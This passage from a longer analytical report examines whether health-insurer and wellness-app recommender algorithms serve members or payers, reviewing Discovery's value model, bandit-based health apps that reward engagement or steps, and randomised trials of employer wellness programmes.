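Health and spending can also rise together across a population. Among the scheme's members aged 24 to 39, deaths per 100,000 fell by 16.3% between 2014 and 2024, while claims per person rose by 25% after inflation. Among those over 75, deaths fell by 7.8% and claims rose by 28%. Discovery Health attributes the lower death rates to better medicines, earlier diagnosis and healthier behaviour, and the first two often cost money.

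### The study behind the claimed returns

Discovery supports the design with a study of 64,363 members with diabetes between 2013 and 2019, of whom 4,191 died. The researchers divided the data into three overlapping five-year windows. Each window began with a baseline year, then had a period for observing members' habits and another for recording deaths and hospital costs. The researchers used a causal forest, a method that builds many decision trees to find groups that respond differently to a treatment, then averages across the trees. The "treatment" was having a strong habit instead of a poor one.

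| Change from a poor to a strong habit | Deaths | In-hospital costs |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical habit | −16% | −13% |
| Physical activity habit | −18% | −16% |

Discovery calculates from these results that every rand spent on rewards for clinical habits brings the scheme R2.50, and that every rand spent on physical activity brings R3.90. Both figures count savings in hospital costs for a group of members with chronic illness. Discovery reports the fall in deaths separately, so an extra year of life adds nothing to either figure. The returns measure the payer's gain, and the member's could be much larger or smaller.

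Nobody assigned these members to good or bad habits, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between them. They adjusted for age, sex, plan type, the severity of diabetes and high blood pressure, the number of chronic conditions, earlier hospital admissions and past claims, but not for smoking, income or education. Someone who turns up for every blood test probably also drives carefully, eats better and has a job that allows time off for appointments. A causal forest cannot remove the effect of a difference that is missing from its data. Illness can also end a habit, because people who are becoming frail stop exercising before they appear in hospital records. The baseline year reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

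The data also end more than five years before Personal Health Pathways began. The study estimates what happens to people who have strong habits, but the return on rewards depends on how many people form habits because of them and how long those habits last. The R2.50 and R3.90 figures are therefore better read as forecasts than as results. Discovery gives no margin of error for them. Vitality gave one for a later study of about 31,000 members, in which better sleep habits reduced hospital costs by an average of 7%, with a confidence interval of 1.7% to 11.1%. The true reduction could plausibly be a quarter of that average.

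In 2026, Discovery Health raised its estimate of the return on encouraging exercise to R4.97 per rand. The report describes this as an association in one place and as a saving that the spending "delivers" in another, but the evidence it presents supports only an association.

There is stronger evidence that the prompts change behaviour. Vitality compared screening among 220,000 members in part of 2024, before the launch, with the same part of 2025. Among members eligible for the recommendation, the share who completed a general health check rose from 5% to 27%. The share rose from 5% to 25% for prostate screening and from 10% to 21% for mammograms. There was no control group, and Vitality introduced the prompts together with money for completing the recommended actions. But changes this large in one year are hard to explain without the programme.

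### Cost as a label: the Obermeyer study

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed how badly cost can mislead a health algorithm. They studied a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex medical needs. The tool was supposed to find the patients who most needed the limited places, but it was trained to predict future medical cost. As *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, Black patients had less access to care than equally sick white patients and so cost less. The tool treated their lower costs as a sign of better health, so they were less likely to get a place.

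*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the tool predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. A test of its accuracy would therefore have found nothing wrong. The damage came from the developers' choice of cost as the label. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. Obermeyer's team studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and later developed a fairer version, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

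The parallel with Discovery is only partial. The US tool predicted how much a patient would cost, so it favoured people with high spending, while Discovery's value model estimates how much an action would reduce spending. Still, access to care could distort both in the same direction. If a member lives far from a clinic and rarely claims, the records contain little spending to reduce. The model may therefore estimate that a check-up would achieve little, and give it a low rank and a small reward, even if the member has a serious undiagnosed illness. A low propensity would raise the reward but push the check-up further down the list.

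A label based on savings also penalizes a health action for revealing that a patient needs expensive treatment. The US tool did not have this fault, because a patient who needed expensive treatment scored highly on predicted cost and was more likely to get help.

In Discovery's favour, hospital cost is a better proxy for illness than total cost. Patients want to avoid emergencies such as heart attacks, so a model designed to prevent hospital stays will often serve them. The proxy fails for planned operations, because hospital costs fall whether a member avoids a stroke or goes without a new hip. The US findings are a good reason to test Discovery's system for bias, but they are not evidence that it is biased. Discovery has not published such a test, which would compare the value scores of equally ill members across plans, incomes and locations.

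### The shared-value reply

Discovery answers most of these concerns with the shared-value argument. "When our members thrive, we're more profitable," Adrian Gore said at the launch of Vitality AI, according to TechCentral. The insurer uses part of what it saves on claims to pay for members' rewards.

The diabetes study offers some support, because the habits associated with lower hospital costs were also associated with fewer deaths. In *How AI is changing healthcare* (Abdi, 2026), Stipp similarly claims that people who exercised at least three times a week for three years had a 27% lower risk of death and up to 13% lower healthcare costs. If the actions that save the most lives also save the most money, the choice of label makes little difference. But these results concern broad habits, and the recommender has to choose between particular actions. A particular scan or drug could reduce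 deaths but raise costs, even if exercise reduces both.

Clinical guidelines limit the harm that a bad label can do. Discovery takes the recommended frequency of each clinical action from clinical standards, so the value model mainly determines which of several accepted actions comes first. Doctors can also use the system to add recommended actions. Discovery describes one who added a pap smear for a young patient, and the test found abnormal cells.

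The prompts members receive are also hard to reconcile with an insurer trying only to cut next year's bills. Mammograms and colonoscopies cost money at once, and so does treating the cancers they find. Discovery Health reports that first-time screening found breast cancer in about one person in 100 and colon cancer in about one in 34. Medical Brief's *Discovery uses AI prompts to expedite health checks, diagnoses* (2026) reports that prompts to 14,775 clients of the group's life insurer in 2025 led to 47 severe-illness claims, 32 of them for early-stage cancers. So either the value model covers several years, or guidelines and other goals override it.

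Discovery can also point out that the programme is free and voluntary. Members see the reasons for a recommendation, and they still get credit if they complete an action but the scheme does not pay the claim. These features do protect members, but only partly. The explanation that Stipp described to Thomas lists the data behind a prompt. Lindiwe would learn from it that her diabetes led to the HbA1c test, but not that expected savings had ranked the test above something else. Under Discovery's rules, members have to pay for any action their plan doesn't cover, and those who leave the programme lose unused rewards. Customers of Discovery's bank or Vitality, however, keep their Discovery Miles, the group's rewards currency.

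The strongest part of the reply is that members keep the savings. Discovery Health Medical Scheme is an independent non-profit body under South Africa's Medical Schemes Act. It has no shareholders, so money it does not spend on one member's hospital stay can pay for another member's care or hold down everyone's contributions. On this view, a recommender that saves the scheme money works for the members as a group.

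That changes the conflict of interest without removing it. The scheme covers 2.7 million people, so a member who goes without a R36,000 operation receives a negligible share of the saving. Members benefit from low contributions, but also from getting expensive care when they need it. A fair scheme has to balance these interests, and it may be reasonable to consider cost, but members would need to know that their health app is part of how the scheme does this.

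The scheme did not build the app, either. Its administrator, Discovery Health (Pty) Ltd, is a separate company within a group that has shareholders, and another group company sells Vitality. The non-profit argument also does not apply to Vitality AI, which the group is taking to commercial insurers. Moonstone reports that the group's UK health insurer made an operating profit of £83.6 million in the year to June 2026. In its announcement, Vitality names longer life and lower healthcare costs as goals of the partnership with Google, and adds that the partnership should improve insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. A lower loss ratio raises a commercial insurer's profit unless competition or regulation forces it to lower its premiums.

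### What the documents leave out

The most important omission is how often the best action for the member differs from the one that saves the scheme the most money. Discovery publishes no case in which its models rated an action as good for a member but expensive for the scheme, and it does not explain what the software does with such an action. The software could rank it on its health benefits anyway, leave it to doctors, or drop it because its value is negative.

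The documents also do not state the period over which the value model counts savings, which could determine whether a flu vaccination ranks above colon cancer screening. They do not give the full list of possible actions or explain who decides what belongs on it. A cost label, good or bad, has no effect on an action that is not on the list.

Discovery has the data to test whether ranking health actions by lives saved would give members different advice from ranking them by money saved. It has already estimated how habits affect deaths and hospital costs for the same 64,363 people. With similar estimates for individual actions, it could rank each member's options both ways and count how often the top recommendation changed. "Shared value" would be a fair description of the system if the recommendation changed for one member in fifty, but if it changed for one in three, the choice of which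 saving to rank by would determine the advice that hundreds of thousands of people receive.

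## Published learning algorithms: rewarding app use in place of health

Discovery describes its models in general terms, and most companies publish less. University researchers who build health apps usually publish the exact reward signal and their reasons for choosing it. They want participants to become healthier and have little to gain from keeping people on an app, but some have still built algorithms that reward app use. Their papers show how sensible people make that choice.

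### How a contextual bandit works

Most of these apps choose their messages with a contextual bandit. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only that option's reward, like a gambler trying a row of slot machines. A contextual bandit also bases its choice on circumstances such as the time of day or the weather. Trials of health apps most often use a kind of bandit called Thompson sampling, according to *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025).

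Suppose an app has to decide whether to send a notification when a user arrives at a shop. The reward is 1 if the user opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise. Thompson sampling then works like this:

1. The app records the context, for example a supermarket on a weekday evening.
2. For each option (sending a notification or staying silent), the algorithm holds a range of plausible values for the chance that the user will open the app. The range is wide when there is little data.
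3. The algorithm draws one value at random from each range, with likelier values coming up more often.
4. It takes the option with the higher draw.
5. It records the reward and uses it to narrow the ranges at the next update.

Suppose a user has opened the app after 8 of 20 notifications, and on 3 of 10 occasions when the algorithm sent none. Notifications look better, but with so little data, sending one wins the draw only about two times in three. At the same rates with ten times as much data, sending would win about 96% of the time. The algorithm therefore experiments a lot at first and less as the evidence builds up.

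Nothing in these steps refers to health. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that marketers and online shops use the same methods to target advertisements and adjust prices. A programmer could turn a diet app into a sales app by changing what counts as a 1.

### LowSalt4Life 2: a salt app that rewards app use

LowSalt4Life 2, a trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health, tested an app meant to help people with high blood pressure eat less sodium. The trial had two groups of 200 people each, according to *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps*. One group had the app alone. The other also received notifications on arriving at a grocery store or restaurant, because Americans get most of their sodium from processed and restaurant food.

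For the first two months, the app sent these notifications at random on 80% of visits. The researchers then split the second group in two. Half continued as before, while a Thompson sampling algorithm decided when to notify the other half. The stated objective was to lower sodium intake, but the algorithm was designed to increase engagement. Its reward was 1 if the person used the app within 30 minutes of arriving and 0 if not.

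Gonzalez and colleagues explain why they rewarded app use. They wanted to know whether people made low-sodium choices, but no sensor could detect this. Asking people at every visit would have burdened them and left many gaps, and their answers might have been inaccurate. Laboratory tests could not measure a choice made minutes earlier. App use was at least related to the goal, since people might open the app to look up a low-salt dish or a substitute for a salty product. A thirty-minute window was long enough to catch that kind of use and short enough to exclude most unrelated use.

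Each step in this argument is reasonable, but the resulting reward signal cannot distinguish some very different shopping trips.

| What the shopper does | Low-salt choice? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a low-salt soup in the app and buys it | Yes | 1 |
| Opens the app, then buys the usual salty soup | No | 1 |
| Buys the low-salt soup from habit, without the app | Yes | 0 |
| Ignores the app and buys the usual salty soup | No | 0 |

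Gonzalez and colleagues expected the third case to become a problem. Early in the trial, few participants would think about sodium without help, so app use would be a good sign. By the final month, someone who had changed their habits might no longer need the app, and engagement would "no longer be a good proxy". They thought the algorithm might then send fewer messages than they would like. They accepted this because people tire of notifications, and they plan to examine after the trial whether the reward was suitable.

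Rewarding app use in place of health is fairly harmless for people who have formed the habit, because the app leaves them alone. But the algorithm earns equally little reward for contacting someone who has given up. The reward also favours notifying a person who opens the app every time but never changes what they buy.

It also helped that the algorithm had only two options, to send a notification or stay silent. If it could also have offered quizzes, badges or streaks, the same reward would have favoured whatever brought successful shoppers back to an app they no longer needed. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of engagement describes this problem, and a vendor that charges per active user would have a financial reason not to fix it.

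The University of Michigan's registry entry for the trial, *lowsalt4life a mobile application to reduce sodium intake and blood pressure*, sets the main outcomes in months 1 and 2, before the algorithm took over. The main results therefore will not show whether the algorithm reduced anyone's sodium intake. The researchers collected only exploratory data in the following four months.

Researchers have also optimized for app use in Drink Less, an app for adults at risk of harmful drinking. One trial tested its 8 p.m. notifications on 349 people for 30 days to find the wording that produced the most engagement. *BFTS* (2026) later used the trial's data to compare bandit algorithms, with a reward of 1 if the person opened the app by 9 p.m. An algorithm therefore gets a higher reward if, during that hour, someone opens the app while drinking than if they stay sober and don't open it.

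### HeartSteps: rewarding steps and counting the burden

Walking is easier to measure than salt intake. HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, began with a six-week trial of 37 sedentary adults, in which it sent suggestions at random. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* reports that a suggestion raised the average step count by 24%, but that the effect faded during the trial.

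*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) used those results to design a learning algorithm for a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure. The algorithm decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion. Its reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the user takes in the next 30 minutes, so going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. *Did we personalize?* (2023), which analyses data from 91 users, lists engagement with the app among the algorithm's inputs. Engagement can help the algorithm predict who will respond, but increasing it adds nothing to the reward.

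Liao and colleagues warn that an algorithm chasing immediate rewards may send too many messages. Each one can produce a few extra steps now while making the person less responsive later. They therefore track a "dosage" of recent messages:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision

If the app sent a suggestion every time, the dosage would climb towards 20. A day without messages would reduce it by about 23%. The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate how much another message would reduce future steps, and it becomes more likely to send one as the chance that the immediate gain exceeds this loss increases. The researchers kept the probability of sending between 10% and 80% so that the algorithm would continue to learn and they could analyse the results.

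This reward is a much closer measure of health than opening an app, but it is still imperfect. If a message prompts someone to move their evening walk to lunchtime, the algorithm records a success even though they walk no further that day.

### DIAMANTE: rewarding the next day's steps

DIAMANTE used a longer window. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. The control group received only a weekly question about mood. A second group also received daily messages chosen at random, and a third received daily messages chosen by Thompson sampling, with the coming day's step count as the reward.

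The main reported result was a 19% increase in daily steps in the third group, compared with 1.6% in the random-message group and 3.9% in the control group, but the estimates behind those percentages are less impressive.

| Group | Daily steps at start | Gain over 24 weeks | Daily steps at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned messages | 3,197 | 606 | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 | 3,757 |
| Control | 3,480 | 136 | 3,616 |

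The group that received messages chosen by the algorithm started lowest and finished only 46 steps ahead of the group that received random ones. The starting differences were not statistically significant, but people who begin a study at an unusually low level often rise towards their normal level anyway. The algorithm may well have helped, but the trial is weaker evidence of this than the 19% figure makes it seem.

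The algorithm also sent more messages than random selection did. It sent no feedback message 6% of the time, compared with 19.5% in the random group, and no motivational message 9.3% of the time, compared with 24.3%. This fits Liao and colleagues' warning, since the reward did not penalize the algorithm for wearing people out. Part of any benefit could therefore have come from sending more messages rather than choosing better ones.

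### REINFORCE: rewarding medication-taking

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the REINFORCE trial, which randomised 60 diabetes patients whose blood sugar was above target. For six months, 29 of them received daily texts chosen by a bandit algorithm from Microsoft, and 31 received no such texts. The algorithm's reward was the share of the day's diabetes pills that a patient took, as measured by electronic pill bottles.

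Average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Lauffenburger and colleagues estimated that the texts raised adherence by 13.6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The texts probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. No group received non-personalised texts, so the trial cannot show whether the learning added anything. Lauffenburger and colleagues left the effect on long-term clinical outcomes to future research.

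### A vendor that rewarded steps

Companies can use this kind of reward too. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial called PEARL among US users of Fitbit, which Google owns. Many of the researchers work for Google. The bandit chose among six message themes and two delivery times. Its reward was the percentage change in a user's steps over the next 24 hours, compared with that user's baseline. This gave more weight to step increases by less active users. An extra 500 steps counted as 25% for someone who usually walked 2,000 and 7% for someone who usually walked 7,000.

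The trial enrolled 13,463 people, and the main analysis covered the 7,711 who met the entry criteria and had enough step data. After one month, the bandit's group was walking 296 more steps a day than a control group without the messages, after adjusting for starting levels. After two months, it was walking 210 more steps a day than the control group and 147 more than a group that received random messages, but the difference from the random-message group was not statistically significant. The researchers had named four primary comparisons, which did not include the one between the bandit and the control group, and none of the four was significant. They also registered the trial retrospectively.

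Google makes money from the Fitbit, which counts steps, so a reward based on steps suits the company reasonably well. The algorithm receives no reward for a walk taken without the device. Even so, PEARL shows that a vendor can train a recommender on behaviour outside the app, at least when a sensor already records it.

### Short-term rewards and lasting health

Steps and pills are still proxies for health. Zhao (2026) reviews the field in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* and finds that the reward in apps for chronic illness is "frequently a short-term behavioral proxy". Whether increasing it improves durable health "remains a separate question". App studies use randomised experiments more often than studies of hospital treatment do, but they tend to measure what people do in the next hour or day. Hospital studies measure more meaningful outcomes, such as survival,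 but mostly rely on old records.

Zhao also points out that rewarding adherence can ignore whether the treatment helps. In REINFORCE, for example, the algorithm would have received the same reward whether or not the pill still suited the patient. Zhao recommends that researchers record who chose the objective and whose outcomes count, and that they test whether a small change in the reward leads to very different decisions. If it does, the objective has a problem, and a high score on one version of it means little.

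One small trial did connect a behavioural reward to a clinical measure. In *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*, Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues (2017) sent messages to 27 sedentary people with type 2 diabetes, using an algorithm that Liao and colleagues describe as maximising the increase in active minutes. Lauffenburger and colleagues report that people who received the algorithm's messages became more active and had lower HbA1c than those who received standard weekly texts. This is encouraging, but a trial of 27 people is too small to establish that an algorithm rewarded for activity also improves HbA1c.

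Researchers can also choose a slower reward. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm designed for a 36-week trial that was due to start in autumn 2026. The algorithm's reward is based on people's weekly answers about how being active makes them feel, because people who enjoy exercise are more likely to keep it up. It also models the possibility that frequent suggestions make the app seem less useful.

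Rewarding health instead of app use makes learning much slower. The app makes up to twelve decisions a week but receives only one reward, so the algorithm has to work out which suggestion led to it. When people skip the questionnaire, the algorithm has to estimate their answer. If the reward is based on whether people open the app, the algorithm gets a clear result within half an hour every time, which makes engagement an attractive measure for engineers even when nobody is trying to sell anything.

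### Personify Health: a recommender that learns from platform use

Personify Health sells wellbeing programmes and health-plan administration to employers. According to the company's description for employers (Personify Health, 2025), its Next Best Health Action software uses two kinds of model. Predictive models identify members at risk of particular conditions and recommend content for them. Models built with AWS Personalize, Amazon's recommendation service, analyse how members use the platform and recommend what similar members used. The company planned to replace the system in 2026 with an engine called Discover.

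A company can learn from usage data without trying to increase usage. It could use the data only to avoid suggesting things that people never open. But a model that recommends what similar members used is likely to favour popular content whether or not it works. If members similar to a smoker mostly join step challenges and skip the material on quitting, that part of the system will tend to suggest another step challenge to the smoker.

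Whether the risk models correct this depends on how Personify Health combines the two parts, which it does not explain. A risk model identifies who is likely to develop diabetes but, unlike Discovery's value model, does not estimate how much any action would help. A member at high risk could still receive popular diabetes content that has no effect on blood sugar.

Personify Health tells employers that AI personalisation leads to more engagement, better health, lower costs and more efficient use of care managers, but gives no figures for any of these. The claims make sense if people use the platform more, become healthier and then cost less. The company can easily demonstrate increased use from the platform's own records, but it needs evidence that this use makes people healthier.

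### Whether more engagement improves health

A correlation between app use and health could mislead in either direction. Selection makes apps look more effective than they are, because keen users tend to look after themselves anyway. But apps look less effective than they are if people stop using them once they have changed their habits, as Gonzalez and colleagues expected.

*A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* examined how app engagement and walking were related over time in ten participants from a year-long HeartSteps trial. Following the same people day by day removes some of the effect of differences between keen and reluctant users. But the researchers needed fairly complete records, so they chose people with less than 40% of their main data missing. We can therefore learn little from their results about people who abandon an app. The researchers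 also did not assign participants to use the app more or less.

A direct test would randomly assign people to versions of an app that differed only in how strongly they encouraged use, then compare blood pressure or blood sugar months later. None of the trials described here did this, but some came close. In PEARL, one group received a randomly chosen message every day and the control group received none. If more contact with an app were enough to get people moving, the first group should have walked more. After two months, the difference was 63 steps a day, which was not statistically significant, although the margin of error included a gain of up to about 230. Both groups also received Fitbit's normal reminders to be active. In DIAMANTE, people who received random daily messages gained fewer steps than people who received only the weekly question.

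The LowSalt4Life pilot trial compared people who had the app with people who did not. *Effects of a Novel Contextual Just-In-Time Mobile App Intervention (LowSalt4Life)* reports that after eight weeks, sodium intake had fallen more in the app group according to a food questionnaire and an estimate from single urine samples. There was no significant difference in sodium in 24-hour urine collections or systolic blood pressure. The app may work, but the pilot did not vary how much people used it, so it cannot show that more use would have worked better.

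Nor is it well established that people benefit more from app messages they like. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, tested messages written by a language model in a 30-day trial with 54 active participants. People rated these messages well above standard ones, but changes in their motivation to exercise were small and uncertain, and only some participants completed both surveys. PEARL's exit survey is another reason for caution, because 49% of control-group respondents said they would recommend the trial's messages to friends or family, although they had never received one.

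## Randomised trials of employer wellness programmes

Employers buy wellness programmes hoping that healthier staff will cost less to insure and take fewer sick days. In 2018, more than four in five large US firms offered one, according to J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States*. The shared-value argument predicts that employer and employee both gain if the programmes work, but two large randomised trials found no significant improvement in measured health and no significant savings. These results raise the question of what else an employer might gain.

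### The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study

Jones, Molitor and Reif ran a trial at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, described in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2020). In July 2016 they invited 12,459 employees to complete a health survey for a $30 gift card, and 4,834 did. They randomly assigned 3,300 of these people to a treatment group, which could join a new programme called iThrive, and the other 1,534 to a control group, which could not.

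iThrive had the usual ingredients. Participants had a health screening, completed an online questionnaire about their habits and received a score card suggesting what to improve. They then chose from activities such as weight management, tai chi and help with quitting smoking. They could take part in paid working time, and could earn between $50 and $350 in the first year, depending on a random draw. In the treatment group, 56% completed the screening and questionnaire, 27% completed an autumn activity and 22% a spring one.

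After a year, Jones and colleagues found a significant effect on only two of 42 outcomes. People in the treatment group were about four percentage points more likely to say they had ever had a health screening, and 5.7 points more likely to think that management made health and safety a priority. The second effect had faded a year later. Medical spending averaged $580 a month in the treatment group and $569 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The programme had no significant effect on sick leave, promotions, visits to the campus gym or entries in a popular local running event.

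The researchers followed medical claims and employment records for 30 months. Over that period, their estimate of the effect on spending was an extra $5.70 a month per person offered the programme, with a 95% confidence interval from a saving of $34 to an extra cost of $45. (They capped the most extreme bills so that a few very ill people would not dominate the result.)

*Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health*, by Reif, Chan and colleagues, examines clinical measures in the same trial. After 24 months, the programme had no significant effect on measured physical health, diagnoses or use of health care, although more people in the treatment group reported having a primary care doctor. AJMC's *What benefits can a workplace wellness program provide employees* reports that the treatment group also slightly lowered their estimates of their own chances of having obesity, high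 cholesterol, high blood pressure or impaired glucose.

### The BJ's Wholesale Club trial

*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) tested a programme at BJ's Wholesale Club, a US chain of warehouse stores. Song and Baicker randomly chose 20 of 160 worksites to receive the programme, covering about 4,000 of 32,974 employees. Because they randomised whole worksites, their results include any influence that colleagues have on each other. Dietitians taught eight modules on subjects such as nutrition, exercise and stress, and employees at the chosen sites completed an average of 1.3.

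After 18 months, 69.8% of respondents at the treatment sites said they exercised regularly, compared with 61.9% at the control sites. Respondents at the treatment sites were also more likely to say they were actively managing their weight (69.2% compared with 54.7%). Song and Baicker found no significant effect on 27 other self-reported outcomes, ten clinical measures (including blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index), 38 measures of medical spending and use, or absenteeism, job tenure or job performance.

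Employees may have exercised more without their weight or blood pressure changing within 18 months. But recent lessons about exercise may also have made them more likely to say they exercised. Fewer than half the employees at the treatment sites completed the surveys and health measurements, so differences between those who took part and those who didn't could have affected these results. The spending and employment results are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from administrative records.

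The three-year results were similar. MedCity News (2021) reports no significant difference in health outcomes, spending or staff retention between the 25 worksites that had by then received the programme and the 135 that had not. More employees at the treatment sites still reported healthy behaviour, according to BenefitsPRO's *Wellness program study shows mixed findings after three years* (2021).

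In a well-known 2010 review written with David Cutler, Song and Baicker had supported the industry's case, finding that medical costs fell by $3.27 for every dollar that employers spent on wellness.

### What the trials did not test

Both trials tested whole programmes designed before AI recommenders were common. Illinois employees picked their own activities from a menu, while the BJ's programme offered everyone the same modules. The results therefore cannot show whether a particular recommendation, such as a prompt to book a colonoscopy, helps the person who receives it. A programme with no detectable average effect could still give excellent advice to a few people and useless advice to the rest.

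The trials also do not show whose objective a programme pursued, because a programme can fail to improve employees' health whether or not that was its sincere aim. Jones and colleagues designed iThrive themselves, following experts' recommendations, with outside funding for the programme and the rewards.

An editorial published with the first BJ's results argued that broad programmes may lack the "intensity, duration, and focus" to produce significant effects quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). It suggested targeting workers at higher risk, or behaviours with larger benefits. Vendors now say AI can do roughly this, and software that ranks actions by their value to each member, as Discovery's does, might well succeed where a menu of classes did not. A fair test would randomly assign employees to such a recommender or to an ordinary programme. But even a good recommender would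 have to reach the people who could benefit, and Jones and colleagues suspect that many of them decline to take part.

### The same employees, with and without randomisation

Most earlier studies compared employees who joined a programme with employees who did not. Jones and colleagues could test this method by applying it to a programme for which they also had randomised data.

The randomised estimate is the difference in average outcomes between everyone in the treatment group and everyone in the control group, divided by the share of the treatment group who took part. For example, if offering a programme changes average spending by $10 a month and half the people take part, the estimated effect is $20 a month per participant. This assumes that the offer has no effect on people who ignore it.

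For the observational estimate, the researchers discarded the control group and compared people in the treatment group who completed the screening and questionnaire with those who did not. They adjusted for differences between the two groups using a statistical method that chose from a long list of characteristics, including past spending, age, salary and answers to the health survey.

| Outcome in the first year | Randomised estimate | Participants compared with non-participants |
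|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | +$52 | −$104 |
| Share entering the 2017 running event | −1.1 points | +2.4 points |

The randomised estimates don't show the benefits that the right-hand column suggests. An employer with only that column could reasonably conclude that iThrive saved about $1,250 a year for each participant and got people running. The randomised estimate for spending is imprecise and doesn't show that iThrive raised costs, but its 99% confidence interval just excludes a saving as large as $104 a month.

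The difference comes from selection. In the 13 months before iThrive began, people who later completed the screening and questionnaire spent $115 a month less on medical care than those who did not. They were also more likely to have entered a running event. Adjusting for past spending and dozens of other characteristics did not remove the bias, presumably because people's plans and motivation also matter. Someone who has just decided to get fit may sign up for both a wellness programme and a race, and a survey from the previous summer would not have recorded that decision.

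The programme appealed most to people who saw doctors occasionally and had moderate salaries, rather than simply to the healthy. Participants were less likely than non-participants to have very high medical spending or none at all. They were also less likely to be in the lowest-paid quarter of staff or among the highest paid.

Jones and colleagues also collected 112 earlier estimates of the effects of wellness programmes on medical spending and absenteeism. Their own confidence intervals excluded 84% of these estimates. Selection probably explains part of the gap, but the intervals also excluded almost all of the earlier randomised estimates. The researchers suggest publication bias as another explanation for those. Among earlier studies that reported margins of error, those without a statistically significant effect appeared to be only a third as likely to be published as those that found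 significant savings.

### Attracting staff who cost less

Employers, like insurers, can gain from selection if wellness benefits attract people with low medical costs or persuade them to stay. Jones and colleagues calculated how large this effect would need to be to cover the cost of iThrive. The programme cost $271 per participant, and participants' medical spending during its first year was $1,658 lower than non-participants'. Replacing a non-participant with a participant would therefore save $1,387 after the programme's cost. About 22% of the university's eligible staff had joined the study and would complete the screening if offered it. Raising that share by 4.3 percentage points, to about 26%, would cover the cost of the whole programme.

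The trial gave no sign that this happened through retention. About a fifth of employees had left after 30 months, and the confidence interval excluded a reduction in departures of more than 2.4 percentage points. The programme might still have helped the university recruit healthier people, but the trial could not measure this because everyone in it already worked there. Selection is therefore a plausible financial reason to buy a wellness programme, but there is no evidence that it works. A simpler explanation is that many employers believe the claims about savings or know that staff like the benefit.

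### Vitality's figures for US employers

Employers have good reason to look for savings. In an August 2026 survey, 127 companies forecast a median 9.2% rise in health costs for 2027 if they changed nothing. Reed and Goldman (2026) add in *Workplace insurance pain* that actual costs had exceeded employers' predictions for three years. In September, Vitality launched its AI platform in the US, citing three figures. Randall (2026) lists the figures and the companies that reviewed them in *Vitality AI targets rising employer costs with health data*.

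| Vitality's claim | Who was compared | Reviewer | What the reviewer supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims costs 4% lower | Highly engaged and less engaged members | Arbital Health | The method and calculations |
| Return on investment of 180% | The same members, after programme costs | Arbital Health | The method and calculations |
| Claims costs 15% lower at higher status | Members of higher and lower status | Validation Institute | Status as a way to classify members by risk |

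The first two figures are older than the AI platform. Vitality published them in February 2024, based on a study of about 40,000 people at five employers. Vitality (2024) matched highly engaged members with less engaged ones of similar age, sex, location, family relationship to the employee and number of chronic conditions. Between 2018 and 2022, the highly engaged members' claims averaged $462 a year less. Vitality's original announcement put the total saving at $39.8 million over five years, which implies about 17,000 engaged members in a typical year. Spreading their savings across everyone registered gives the 4%.

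Arbital Health's actuaries found that the methods were consistent with good industry practice and that the calculations were reasonable. Their review is a useful check against careless arithmetic, but the industry usually relies on the kind of comparison that gave a misleading result at Illinois. The Illinois researchers adjusted for far more than the five characteristics Vitality lists, and still found an apparent saving of about $1,250 a year that the randomised comparison did not support. Vitality's $462 is little more than a third of that, so selection alone could plausibly produce it.

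Serious illness could also add to the difference, as it could in Discovery's diabetes study, because it can stop members from exercising just as their claims rise. Accounting for the number of chronic conditions does not fully solve this, because one person can be much sicker than another with the same number.

None of this rules out savings from Vitality's programme. A 4% cut in the Illinois control group's first-year spending would have been about $23 a month, which is within the trial's 30-month confidence interval. The employers in Vitality's study had used its programme for at least seven years, much longer than iThrive lasted. Arbital pointed out that comparing highly engaged members with less engaged ones, instead of with people who did not engage at all, could understate the savings. Vitality also reported that engaged members' claims grew more slowly over time, which is harder to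 explain by fixed differences between people.

But the study left out the cost of medicines, which could matter if engaged members take more of them. PNHP, a US campaign group for doctors, quotes a study of another employer's wellness programme, which reduced hospital costs but increased other medical costs by a similar amount. Vitality also describes the return both as "180%" and as "1.8 times". If each dollar spent brought back $1.80, the employer's net return was 80%.

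The Validation Institute, a company that reviews health programmes for employers, supported a narrower claim about the 15% figure. Its entry, *Vitality Group*, calls Vitality status a "credible risk classifier/segmentation tool" and notes that future claims are lower at higher status. Status would sort people correctly by risk even if fit people simply reached Platinum more easily.
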